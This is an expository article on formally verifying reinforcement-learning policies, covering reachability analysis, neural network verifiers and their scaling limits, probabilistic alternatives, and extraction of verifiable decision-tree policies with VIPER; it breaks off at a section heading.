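# Symbolic learning and formal verification in reinforcement learning, and the problem of scale

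## What would a formal guarantee for a reinforcement-learning agent consist of?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current state of its environment and chooses an action. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the state consists of the position and speed of a cart and the angle and angular speed of a pole hinged on top of it, and the action is a push to the left or right. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that is higher when things go better. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, usually written π. A learning algorithm runs the policy, records which actions led to more reward, and changes the policy to choose those actions more often. Each change is called an update, and training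 repeats this cycle many times.

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over episodes of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t.

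Formal verification proves, by mathematical argument or exhaustive computation, that a system meets a stated property in every case its model allows. A formal guarantee for a reinforcement-learning agent consists of a claim of the form "this policy never violates this property in any environment this model covers", together with its proof.

### Why a high average return does not exclude rare violations

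Suppose a simulated robot earns 1,000 points for an episode without a fall and none for an episode with one. If it falls once in 110,000 episodes, its average score is 999.99, and eliminating the last falls would barely raise it. That failure rate comes from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), in which a simulated humanoid trained for about 300,000 episodes to stand still fell about once in 110,000. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of finding a fall. In general, to be confident that a failure rate is below ε, a tester needs at least 1/ε episodes. If a car maker judged that one at-fault accident outweighed 100 million faultless miles, it would have to drive at least 100 million test miles.

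Uesato and colleagues found falls far faster by training a second network to predict how likely the agent was to fall from a given starting position. The network learned from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. The researchers then drew many new starting positions at random and tested the final agent on those with the highest predicted risk. But a search that finds no failures proves nothing about untested cases.

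Penalties for unsafe behaviour do not guarantee safety either. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) counted safety violations during training on ten control problems. They tested DDPG, a standard algorithm, with a penalty for violations in its reward, and CPO, which is designed to respect safety constraints while it learns. Each violated the safety property on eight of the ten problems, and CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run on a pendulum task.

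In CartPole the reward covers the safety constraint completely, so one might expect return and safety to coincide there. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, examined policies for this problem and found none with near-maximal return that their verifier could prove safe for 200 steps. For one of them the proof reached only 27 steps. (A proof that stops early is weaker evidence than an observed fall, because the verifier can raise false alarms.)

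A policy helps determine which states it meets, so small errors can carry it, over many steps, into states that training hardly visited. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) describes a mild case in which a simulated humanoid learns to imitate 40 recorded motions. The average return reached its target while a few motions still failed, and the states just before the hardest spot had received about 1 per cent of the practice.

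### The three objects in the claim, and their symbolic forms

A verifier needs the policy, the environment and the property in a form it can compute with. Symbolic learning, which means learning an explicit symbolic object from data or from a neural network, can supply any of the three.

Most current agents use a neural network as their policy. The network passes the state through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and its individual weights have no meaning on their own. A symbolic policy instead has an explicit, restricted form. A decision tree, for instance, compares one state variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which specifies the action. König and colleagues point out that a tree divides the state space into boxes, one per leaf, with a single action in each, so a verifier can split a set of states along the box borders and treat the action as constant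 in each piece. Anderson and colleagues use piecewise linear policies, which divide the state space by linear inequalities and apply one linear formula in each region. Because of these restrictions, a small tree or a handful of linear pieces may be unable to express the best behaviour.

The environment can also have a neural or a symbolic model. Many agents that explore on their own learn a latent world model, a network that predicts what happens next in an internal representation that people cannot read. *One Life to Learn* (2025) infers a symbolic model instead, writing the rules of a stochastic game environment as executable Python code that people can inspect and edit. Readable code is not enough for a proof, which needs a worst-case model, P#, that maps each state s and action a to a set P#(s, a) containing every next state s′ with positive probability under P(s′ | s, a). A program that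 predicts only the most likely next state fails this requirement, however accurate it is. Anderson and colleagues wrote their worst-case models by hand from the physics of each problem, and replaced functions such as the sine with piecewise linear upper and lower bounds. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that the model can be much simpler than the real system, as long as it covers both the randomness of the environment and what the modeller does not know about it.

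Reinforcement learning normally defines the task through a reward, which a neural network sometimes learns from human judgements. The symbolic counterpart is a specification, a precise statement of the property to be proved. The simplest safety specification names a set of unsafe states, Sᵤ, that the system must never enter. Temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", can express more. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices repeatedly, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and reach the break room at least once. Specifications can also be learned from data. Specification mining extracts formulas from demonstrations or ordinary language, and related methods learn reward machines, small automata that track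 progress through a task and give rewards accordingly. According to Manganaris and colleagues, most of this work has been limited to very simple discrete or classic control problems. A learned specification may also be wrong, in which case a valid proof that the system satisfies it does not guarantee the intended behaviour.

Specifications differ in how much time they cover. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) separate step-wise properties, such as "with an obstacle straight ahead, the policy never chooses forward", from multi-step properties, such as "no trajectory ever ends in a collision". A verifier can check step-wise properties on the policy alone, but it needs a model of the environment to check multi-step ones. A policy that passes every step-wise check can still violate a multi-step property through errors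 that build up over several steps.

### From the worst-case model to a proof

Let S₀ be the set of possible starting states. For any set of states X, let reach₁(π, X) be the set of states that the worst-case model allows one step after X when π chooses the actions. Applying the operation repeatedly gives reach₂, reach₃ and so on. Anderson and colleagues call a policy safe if no state reachable from S₀ in this way is in Sᵤ.

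With continuous variables, the sets of reachable states are infinite and can have complicated shapes, so a verifier usually computes an over-approximation, which is a simpler set, such as a box, that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the box contains no unsafe state, no reachable state is unsafe. The method is therefore sound, meaning it never classifies a policy as safe if it is unsafe in the model. However, it can report a violation that cannot happen, because the box may overlap the unsafe region only in places that no trajectory visits.

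Computing one step after another covers only a finite horizon. A proof for all time can use an inductive invariant, which is a set of states φ that satisfies three conditions:

- S₀ ⊆ φ (every starting state lies in φ)
- reach₁(π, φ) ⊆ φ (no step under π leads out of φ)
- φ ∩ Sᵤ = ∅ (φ contains no unsafe state)

The proof is by induction. The system starts in φ, and if it is in φ at one step it is in φ at the next, so it never leaves. Because φ contains no unsafe states, the system stays safe for any number of steps, even though the second condition covers only one.

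### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a system's state is a single number x, and action a changes it to x + a + w, where w is an unknown disturbance with |w| ≤ 0.1. The system may start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, and a state is unsafe if |x| > 1. The worst-case model includes every possible next state, from x + a − 0.1 to x + a + 0.1.

Under the policy a = −0.5x, the next state is 0.5x + w. If x lies in [−1, 1], then 0.5x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the disturbance widens this to [−0.6, 0.6]. The set φ = [−1, 1] therefore meets all three conditions, because it contains the starting states, every step from it leads into [−0.6, 0.6], which lies inside φ, and it contains no state with |x| > 1. The policy is safe forever, whatever values w takes within its bounds.

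A cruder calculation would have failed to prove this. If the verifier treats x and a as unrelated quantities, the first in [−1, 1] and the second in [−0.5, 0.5], their sum ranges over [−1.5, 1.5]. The disturbance extends that range to [−1.6, 1.6], and the check fails. The result is still a sound over-approximation, but it does not reflect that a is negative whenever x is positive. Splitting [−1, 1] into four equal pieces and repeating the same calculation on each gives next states between −0.85 and 0.85, and the check succeeds. This added precision requires more computation, and the amount grows quickly in larger problems.

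Suppose a policy does nothing, a = 0, from the starting state x = 0. The disturbance w can push the state by up to 0.1 at each step, so the state can reach the bound of 1 after ten steps and pass it at the eleventh. The policy is therefore provably safe for ten steps but no longer. If w is random and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the chance of a violation by the eleventh step is only about 1 in 40 billion, and no practical amount of testing over eleven steps would reveal it. If the system keeps running, it leaves the bounds after roughly 300 steps on average.

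### Which policies and which cases a guarantee covers

Over eleven steps, the do-nothing policy has an excellent probabilistic guarantee but no worst-case guarantee. König and colleagues hold that any probabilistic guarantee is insufficient where safety is critical. That seems too strong as a general rule. A worst-case guarantee requires someone to specify a set that contains every possible disturbance, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods where nobody can do so. If w in the example followed a bell curve, it would have no largest value, and no policy would be safe in the worst case. But a probabilistic guarantee for each step can allow a large total risk over a long period. If each step carries an independent one-in-a-million risk, the risk over a million steps is 63 per cent.

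A guarantee must also specify which policies it covers. Training produces a sequence π₀, π₁, …, πₘ, and a proof for the finished policy πₘ covers none of the earlier ones. In the example, an agent that ends up with a = −0.5x might try a = 0.2x during training, which turns x = 0.9 into 1.08 before any disturbance. This violation hardly matters in a simulator, but it does on a physical robot or in a power grid, where it really happens. Anderson and colleagues therefore require that πᵢ be safe for every i from 0 to m, which includes the policy the agent starts with. In their method, a person constructs that first safe policy by hand.

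### Where a verifier can enter the loop

The earliest engineers can establish a guarantee is before training, when they can compute a region in which some safe action always exists. They then confine the agent to that region from the first episode, as Krasowski and colleagues do in their experiments. Engineers compute the region only once, so it does not account for what the agent later learns. Anderson and colleagues found that such a fixed restriction can hold learning back. On four of their ten problems, their method of revising the restriction during training performed better than a version that never revised it.

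A verifier can also check each action as the policy proposes it. In the one-dimensional example with φ = [−1, 1], an action a is acceptable in state x if |x + a| ≤ 0.9, because the disturbance then cannot push the state outside φ. If an action fails this test, a shield replaces it with another, so the policy itself can be an unverified neural network. The test must finish before the system needs its next action.

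Verifying the policy at each update produces a new proof as the policy changes, so the agent can keep improving while a proof always applies. The verifier must run many times during training, which is practical only if each proof takes little computation.

After training, the policy no longer changes, so a single proof can cover its whole period of use without checks on individual actions. König and colleagues verify their decision trees at this stage. A proof at this stage does not protect the system while it learns. If the proof fails, the developers can train another policy and hope it passes, or use the states where the proof failed to repair the existing one.

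## Why does verification become too expensive?

A few lines of arithmetic proved the one-dimensional system safe because it had one state variable, a one-line policy and a property that could be proved by checking a single step. A realistic agent has a network with hundreds or millions of weights, several state variables and a task that runs for many steps. Each of these increases the computation a proof requires in a different way, and the increases multiply. If the agent is still learning, the whole proof must be redone whenever its policy changes.

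### One network, one decision

The simplest question about a neural policy is whether any state in a given set leads it to choose a forbidden action. Most of the networks that researchers try to verify consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a number z, which is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and has two modes: it outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For any fixed combination of modes, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can quickly find a violating state or prove that this combination allows none. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

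In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified networks of three hundred units each. The 45 networks belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and each has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and five outputs for the possible turn advisories. The Reluplex algorithm extends linear programming so that it fixes the mode of a unit only when it has to. Katz and colleagues also proved that, in general, verifying a ReLU network against linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding a violation, or proving that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case with every known algorithm. Most computer scientists doubt that a fundamentally faster algorithm exists.

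Verification becomes too computationally demanding because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), the report on an annual contest between verification tools, describes test networks built from 3-SAT problems. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. Two more units per variable can detect values strictly between 0 and 1, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at both ends of that range and positive inside it. A verifier that decides whether all these quantities can be zero at once has solved the puzzle. The test networks need only c + 2v hidden units for v variables and c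 clauses, so a puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs 700 hidden units.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, which a trained policy need not be. Over a small set of states, many of a policy's units stay in one mode, and practical verifiers depend on this.

### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

Bound propagation starts from a range for each input and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If a unit's range for z is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit's mode is fixed and the verifier does not need to check the other mode.

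The simplest version uses intervals, and it loses information in the same way as the crude calculation in the one-dimensional example. Consider a small network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, for x between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit's output between 0 and 1 and adds the two maxima to get 2, so it cannot prove that the network's output stays below 1.5. Linear bound propagation tracks how each unit depends on x. Over this range, ReLU(x) never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (−x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the bound is exactly 1, which proves that the output stays below 1.5 without examining any combination of modes.

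When linear bounds are also too loose, the verifier splits the input range in two, or treats the two modes of an undecided unit separately, and computes new bounds for each part. If the example is split at x = 0, each half has one unit on and the other off, and even plain intervals then give the exact maximum. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, discards every part for which the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. Given enough time, it always reaches an answer on a ReLU network. However, each split can double the number of parts, so 40 undecided units could produce a trillion of them. Marzari and colleagues note that the number of verification calls is exponential in the worst case, as NP-hardness would suggest.

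The verifier α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2025 competition, combines these techniques and runs them on graphics processors. The α part adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. The β part incorporates branching decisions into the bounds. The tool also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that rule out combinations of modes the looser bounds would permit. For small networks it can switch to mixed-integer programming, an exact method that represents each mode as a variable with the value 0 or 1. According to its developers, a technique added in 2025 can cut problem size and running time by more than half when the tool verifies neural Lyapunov functions, which are certificates of stability.

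Verification has progressed considerably since Reluplex. The ACAS Xu benchmark contains 186 checks, and Kaulen and colleagues report that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, with some checks never finishing. The 2025 VNN-COMP rules allowed 116 seconds for each check. NeuralSAT and PyRAT placed second and third among seven tools, which ran on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing.

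The largest network on the 2025 list, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but that figure is a poor guide to what tools can verify in general. The list includes networks whether or not any tool succeeds on them, and some of the VGGNet16 properties vary a single pixel while others vary all 150,528 input values. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero. Difficulty depends more on how many units remain undecided over the set of inputs being checked. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that more units are undecided but the output for every input stays the same, and this makes the same property harder to prove. Single checks can still take several days, according to the developers of CORA, a tool from Munich that came fourth.

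Verifiers are also complicated programs that can contain errors. The competition therefore includes a benchmark in which every instance has a hidden violation, so a tool that reports a proof for any of them very likely has a bug.

### Errors that grow with the horizon

All these checks cover one decision. When a verifier computes reachable sets along a trajectory, each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation.

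In the one-dimensional system with the policy a = −0.5x, if the states lie within distance r of zero, the next states lie within 0.5r + 0.1. Starting from r = 0.5, this distance shrinks to 0.35, then 0.275, and approaches 0.2. A verifier that treats x and a as unrelated adds their ranges and gets 1.5r + 0.1 instead. Its distance grows to 0.85 after one step and 1.375 after two, which is already beyond the safety limit of 1. After ten steps it is about 40, and after twenty more than 2,300. Each step takes little computation, but the computed set soon becomes too large to prove that the system is safe.

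Better methods keep more of the relation between state and action, but the problem remains. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 systems in which a neural network controls a physical process. In one, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below a limit that depends on the distance between them. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning, has two hidden layers of 256 units, and makes one decision per second for 40 seconds. Simulated trajectories look stable, but the reachable set computed by CORA, one of the four tools, "explodes over time". No tool proved the property for the original range of starting speeds, and JuliaReach, another of the four, proved it only after its developers halved that range. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the curved shape of the speed limit, so the horizon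 is probably only part of the cause.

The effect of the number of steps is clearer in their version of CartPole, where the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property extends to ten seconds, or 500 decisions. CORA was the only tool to produce a proof, and only with the starting range of each of the four variables cut to 40 per cent, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the computed sets more conservative. The controllers in this competition are also much smaller than the networks in VNN-COMP, with at most 1,000 units and 12 inputs.

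The usual remedy is to divide the starting states into smaller pieces and compute a separate reachable set for each. The number of pieces a proof needs depends on the policy as well as the system. In one benchmark, a robot must steer around an obstacle, using either of two controllers with the same architecture. One was trained in the standard way, and the other was trained to tolerate small variations in its input. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to systems of this kind, needed 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one. Another tool, CORA, took 412 seconds for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one.

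Researchers can avoid the growth over time by verifying only single decisions. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a wheeled robot. At each state evaluated, the method computes the set of all actions the policy could choose if its sensor readings were off by a bounded amount, then checks whether that set stays within safety margins. Errors still build up from layer to layer inside the network, so the paper uses small networks. A policy can also pass this check at nearly every state and still collide. The paper compares TD3, a standard algorithm without safety constraints, with RCPO, which penalises unsafe behaviour. The TD3 policy passed at 98.4 per cent of states and collided in 15 per cent of runs, while the RCPO policy passed at 97.4 per cent and collided in only 4 per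 cent.

### State variables

The most direct exhaustive method divides the state space into a grid and computes, for each cell, which cells the system could enter next. If each variable has 100 cells, the grid has 10⁴ cells for two variables, 10⁸ for four and 10²⁰ for ten. At one byte per cell, the grid for four variables takes up 100 megabytes and the grid for ten takes up 100 million terabytes. The method is therefore feasible for CartPole, which has four variables. The quadrotor in the benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, a small helicopter with four rotors, has 12 and would need 10²⁴ cells.

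The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of agents, because the state of the whole system includes the state of each agent. Two robots with four variables each require 10¹⁶ cells. Marzari and colleagues identify this growth as a central difficulty in verifying teams of agents.

Reachability analysis avoids the grid by tracking a few simple shapes, such as boxes. A box needs only two numbers per variable, so a box in ten variables takes just 20 numbers to store. But boxes lose precision as variables are added. A disc fills 79 per cent of the smallest square around it, whereas a ball in 12 dimensions fills only 0.03 per cent of the smallest box. If the reachable states form a rounded shape, almost everything in the box is unreachable, which makes false alarms more likely. Splitting the box restores precision, but cutting each of 12 variables in half produces 4,096 boxes, and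 cutting each into quarters produces almost 17 million.

Tools reduce the computation by splitting only the variables that matter and by using shapes that fit better than boxes. On the quadrotor benchmark, six of the 12 variables have a range of possible starting values. CROWN-Reach split four of them, which gave 1,024 pieces and a proof in 58 minutes. CORA, which uses curved shapes called polynomial zonotopes, proved the same property in 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. Exponential growth with dimension therefore depends on the method and the problem, and a better shape can delay it considerably, though no known shape works well for every system.

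### Specifications that need memory

To check a property such as "never enter the unsafe region", the verifier needs only the current state. Other properties depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot has to visit ten rooms in any order. Its position does not determine which rooms it has already visited, so the verifier has to record them separately.

The standard method translates the temporal-logic formula into an automaton, a machine whose state stores the relevant part of the history. To track visits to the ten rooms, the automaton needs a state for each possible set of rooms visited so far, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. The verifier then works on the product of the environment and the automaton, where each state pairs an environment state with an automaton state. An environment with 10⁸ cells becomes a product with about 10¹¹ states, and each additional room doubles that number.

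Some temporal-logic formulas produce automata exponentially larger than the formula. Marzari and colleagues conclude that the product of the automaton and the system model makes formal verification intractable for systems with many variables or long horizons. They also find no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification of reinforcement-learning policies, which makes verification methods hard to compare.

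### A new proof after every update

A proof about a network depends on the values of its weights. An update changes those values, and even a small change can move an output across the threshold between two actions, so the old proof no longer applies.

When Anderson and colleagues designed REVEL, they judged repeated verification of neural networks infeasible. REVEL instead verifies a symbolic policy that runs beside the network. In 2020 they reported that state-of-the-art verifiers could not verify a single network from their benchmarks within half an hour. At that rate, 1,000 checks would take at least 500 hours, or about three weeks, and possibly much longer, because the verifiers had not succeeded by the half-hour limit. By comparison, the neural network updates in their experiments took 16 to 73 minutes.

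The half-hour figure is six years old, and Anderson and colleagues do not give tool names or network sizes with it, so it is unclear how long current verifiers would take. The ACAS Xu checks suggest that they would be much faster. But even if each check took one minute, 1,000 checks would take almost 17 hours and account for most of the training time.

Verifying simple symbolic policies can also take a long time. On eight of the ten benchmarks, REVEL spent an average of 87 per cent of its time constructing and verifying new symbolic policies. On one road-following task with noise, this took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for the network updates. On the pendulum and cruise-control tasks, where the safety properties are simpler, it took less than two minutes. Anderson and colleagues suggest reducing this time through incremental verification, which would reuse parts of an earlier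 proof after a small change.

### Recurrent and transformer policies

Most verifiers assume that a policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. Many agents see only part of their environment, so they also have to remember earlier observations. A recurrent network does this with a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before.

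To verify such a policy, one has to know which hidden states can occur. Most existing methods instead unroll the network over a fixed number of steps and vary its inputs within small bounds. Marzari and colleagues regard this as a test of robustness to noise that leaves out uncertainty about the agent's memory. A box around the possible hidden states would also contain states that no real history could produce, and these can cause false alarms. If the hidden state is divided into cells, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as in any other grid. With only ten cells for each number, a hidden state of 64 numbers has 10⁶⁴ cells.

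Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, do not reduce to a linear formula when the modes of their units are fixed, because their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and uses the softmax function, which contains exponentials. Methods that rely on this reduction therefore do not apply. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can still compute linear upper and lower bounds for these operations, but the bounds are looser.

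The developers of α,β-CROWN contributed two transformer image classifiers to VNN-COMP 2025 and deliberately made them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers, three attention heads and about 70,000 parameters. They also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The networks classify roughly 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The property to be proved is that the classification of a single image does not change when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255. A transformer used as a policy may read a history of varying length, and according to Marzari and colleagues such histories are difficult to represent faithfully with existing abstractions.

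### What probabilistic methods give up

If certainty takes too much computation, one can accept a weaker result. Marzari and colleagues compare the options on enumeration, a demanding version of the single-decision problem that involves finding all the states in which a policy chooses an unsafe action. Developers can use these states to see where a policy fails and train it further there. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, which experts believe is harder than finding one.

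One of their test cases is VCAS, a task in which an aircraft climbs or descends to avoid another.

| Method on VCAS | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

PREMAP, which combines inner and outer approximations of the unsafe region, was 500 times faster than exact enumeration, with no measured error, because it did not have to find the whole region. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, was about 21,000 times faster than exact enumeration. Most of the time saved did not depend on probability, since the probabilistic methods only reduced the remaining seconds to fractions of a second. They made more of a difference on a harder task, in which an aircraft joins a formation. PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 79 per cent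 of the unsafe region, while RF-ProVe took 66 seconds to find 90 per cent, with an error of 0.3 per cent.

Sampling is fast because the computation it needs hardly depends on the complexity of the network. Suppose a tool draws states at random from some region and the policy chooses the same kind of action in every sampled state. If the policy chose a different kind of action in more than 0.1 per cent of the region, the chance that 6,905 independent samples would all miss those states would be below 0.1 per cent. The number of samples needed is the same for three state variables or three hundred, and each sample requires only one run of the network.

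RF-ProVe's result is incomplete because it misses almost a tenth of the unsafe region in VCAS, so a state's absence from the result is no evidence that it is safe. Proving safety requires an outer bound that contains every unsafe state, and Marzari and colleagues describe methods for computing such bounds as still limited for large policies. The exceptions that sampling allows are measured as a share of the region's volume, not of the agent's time, so they may be concentrated in the few states that the agent visits most often. The VCAS figures also cover only single decisions, not whole flights.

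Probabilistic methods can address whole trajectories too. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) explains that calculating the exact probability of a violation would require enumerating all possible trajectories. Its method instead samples trajectories, without needing a model of the environment, and calculates upper and lower bounds on that probability that hold with a confidence chosen by the user.

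In exchange, they assume that the trajectories sampled during training are representative of those the agent will encounter in deployment. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption trivial, although they list differences between training and deployment among the main obstacles to safe reinforcement learning. If road conditions change after training, for example, the stated probability may no longer apply. A worst-case proof remains valid no matter how often the disturbances in its model occur.

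## Can a neural policy be replaced by a symbolic one that is easier to check?

The most direct way to avoid verifying a neural network is to replace it with a simpler policy. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a cart-pole policy with only two tests. If the pole's angle is at most −0.014 radians, the policy pushes the cart left. Otherwise, it pushes left if the angular velocity is at most −0.201 radians per second, and right if it is higher. The two tests form a decision tree with three leaves, each covering one box of states.

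For such a tree, the single-decision question is easy to answer. To find out whether any state in a given box causes a push to the left, a verifier compares the box of each leaf labelled "left" with the given one, variable by variable. If any leaf's box overlaps the given one in every variable, the answer is yes. Checking a tree with 1,000 leaves and four state variables takes a few thousand comparisons, far fewer than the number of mode combinations in even a small ReLU network. Short programs are almost as easy to check. If their conditions test weighted sums of the state variables, the regions have slanted sides, and the verifier solves one small linear program per branch.

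A useful tree has to be small as well as effective, because the verifier's work can multiply with each step. When a box overlaps several leaves, the verifier has to cut it into one piece per leaf, and it may have to cut those pieces again at the next step. Three leaves can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pieces after ten steps, and 100 leaves can produce 10,000 pieces after two. Most boxes overlap far fewer leaves than these counts assume, but a large tree can still make a proof infeasible.

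### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

Decision trees are hard to train by trial and error. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports that a tree trained on cart-pole with fitted Q iteration, an older method, scored only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes. The paper's own method, VIPER, first trains a neural network and then trains a tree to imitate it.

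The simplest way to copy a network is to record what it does and fit a tree to the record. But the tree's small mistakes lead it to states that the record does not cover. VIPER therefore collects its examples from the tree's own episodes, an idea it takes from an earlier algorithm, DAgger. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record the states it visits. The current policy is the network in the first round and the latest tree in every later one.
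2. Label each state with the action the network would choose there, and add these examples to the earlier ones.
3. Draw a new training set from all the examples, choosing those where a mistake would be costly more often.
4. Fit a new tree to this training set with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly picks the test that best separates the actions.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best.

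The third step uses the teacher's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the teacher takes action a in state s and follows its own policy afterwards, and V(s) is the expected return if it follows its policy from s onward. The weight of a state is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the expected return lost by taking the worst action. If the pole is upright and almost still, and the expected return is 200 points after a push to the right and 199 after a push to the left, the weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall, and the expected return is 190 after a push to the right and 5 after a push to the left, the weight is 185, so VIPER draws this example 185 times as often as the first.

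Bastani and colleagues show why simply matching the teacher's actions is a poor training goal. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the teacher walks left to an exit near the left end, which gives the highest reward. The right end gives almost as much. A policy that always walks left agrees with the teacher in every state it visits except the one with the exit, where it walks past and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right earns nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere.

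"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" also proves a bound for an idealised version of VIPER. If an episode has T steps and the average weighted training error is ε, the learner's expected return is lower than the teacher's by at most Tε plus a smaller term. In the corresponding bound for DAgger, the main term is multiplied by the largest loss of return that a single wrong action can cause, which can be as large as T when a fall ends the episode. The weights put a similar factor inside ε, but it increases ε only slightly if the learner is accurate in the critical states. The theorem requires a convex loss function, which decision trees do not have, so VIPER uses the same procedure without the guarantee.

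In practice the weighting makes the trees much smaller. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) to play the Atari game Pong perfectly, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

The Pong tree won all 21 points in every test game, as its teacher did. Its inputs are seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, instead of the screen image. Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game's dynamics, so they could not prove anything about whole games. They instead computed how far the state variables could change before the tree's action changed, for five random states. Each computation took under three seconds. The same computation for a neural network, using Reluplex, took 12 to 649 seconds for four of the states and did not finish within an hour for the fifth.

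Bastani and colleagues wrote down the dynamics of a simplified version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent, to check whether the tree could lose. VIPER had produced a tree with 31 nodes that scored the maximum of 250 in tests, but Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas that include arithmetic, found a losing game. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. The original network did not lose from this position, so copying it into a tree had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues could repair this by adding one test at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the proof covers a game of any length. It assumes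 that the ball loses no energy and that its vertical speed never falls below a fixed minimum.

The cart-pole proof is much weaker. The policy had to keep the pole up while the cart moved to the right, and a three-node tree (one test and two leaves) achieved the maximum score of 200. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at the usual 0.02 seconds per step. Bastani and colleagues also replaced the true dynamics with a linear approximation, which is not a worst-case model, so the proof does not strictly apply to the original cart-pole problem. König and colleagues later found trajectories on which VIPER-trained cart-pole trees fail after the tenth step.

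Another cart-pole tree has a guarantee with no time limit. Its teacher was a controller from classical control theory, and each leaf holds a linear formula instead of a fixed action. Bastani and colleagues computed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every trajectory until the system reaches its target. It shows that the system returns to the upright position from any state with all four variables within 0.03 of zero. The computation took 3.9 seconds, and it too used an approximation of the dynamics. The earlier tree with the perfect score was not stable in this sense, and neither was its neural teacher, because the score only required the pole not to fall.

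### Searching for a program and its proof together

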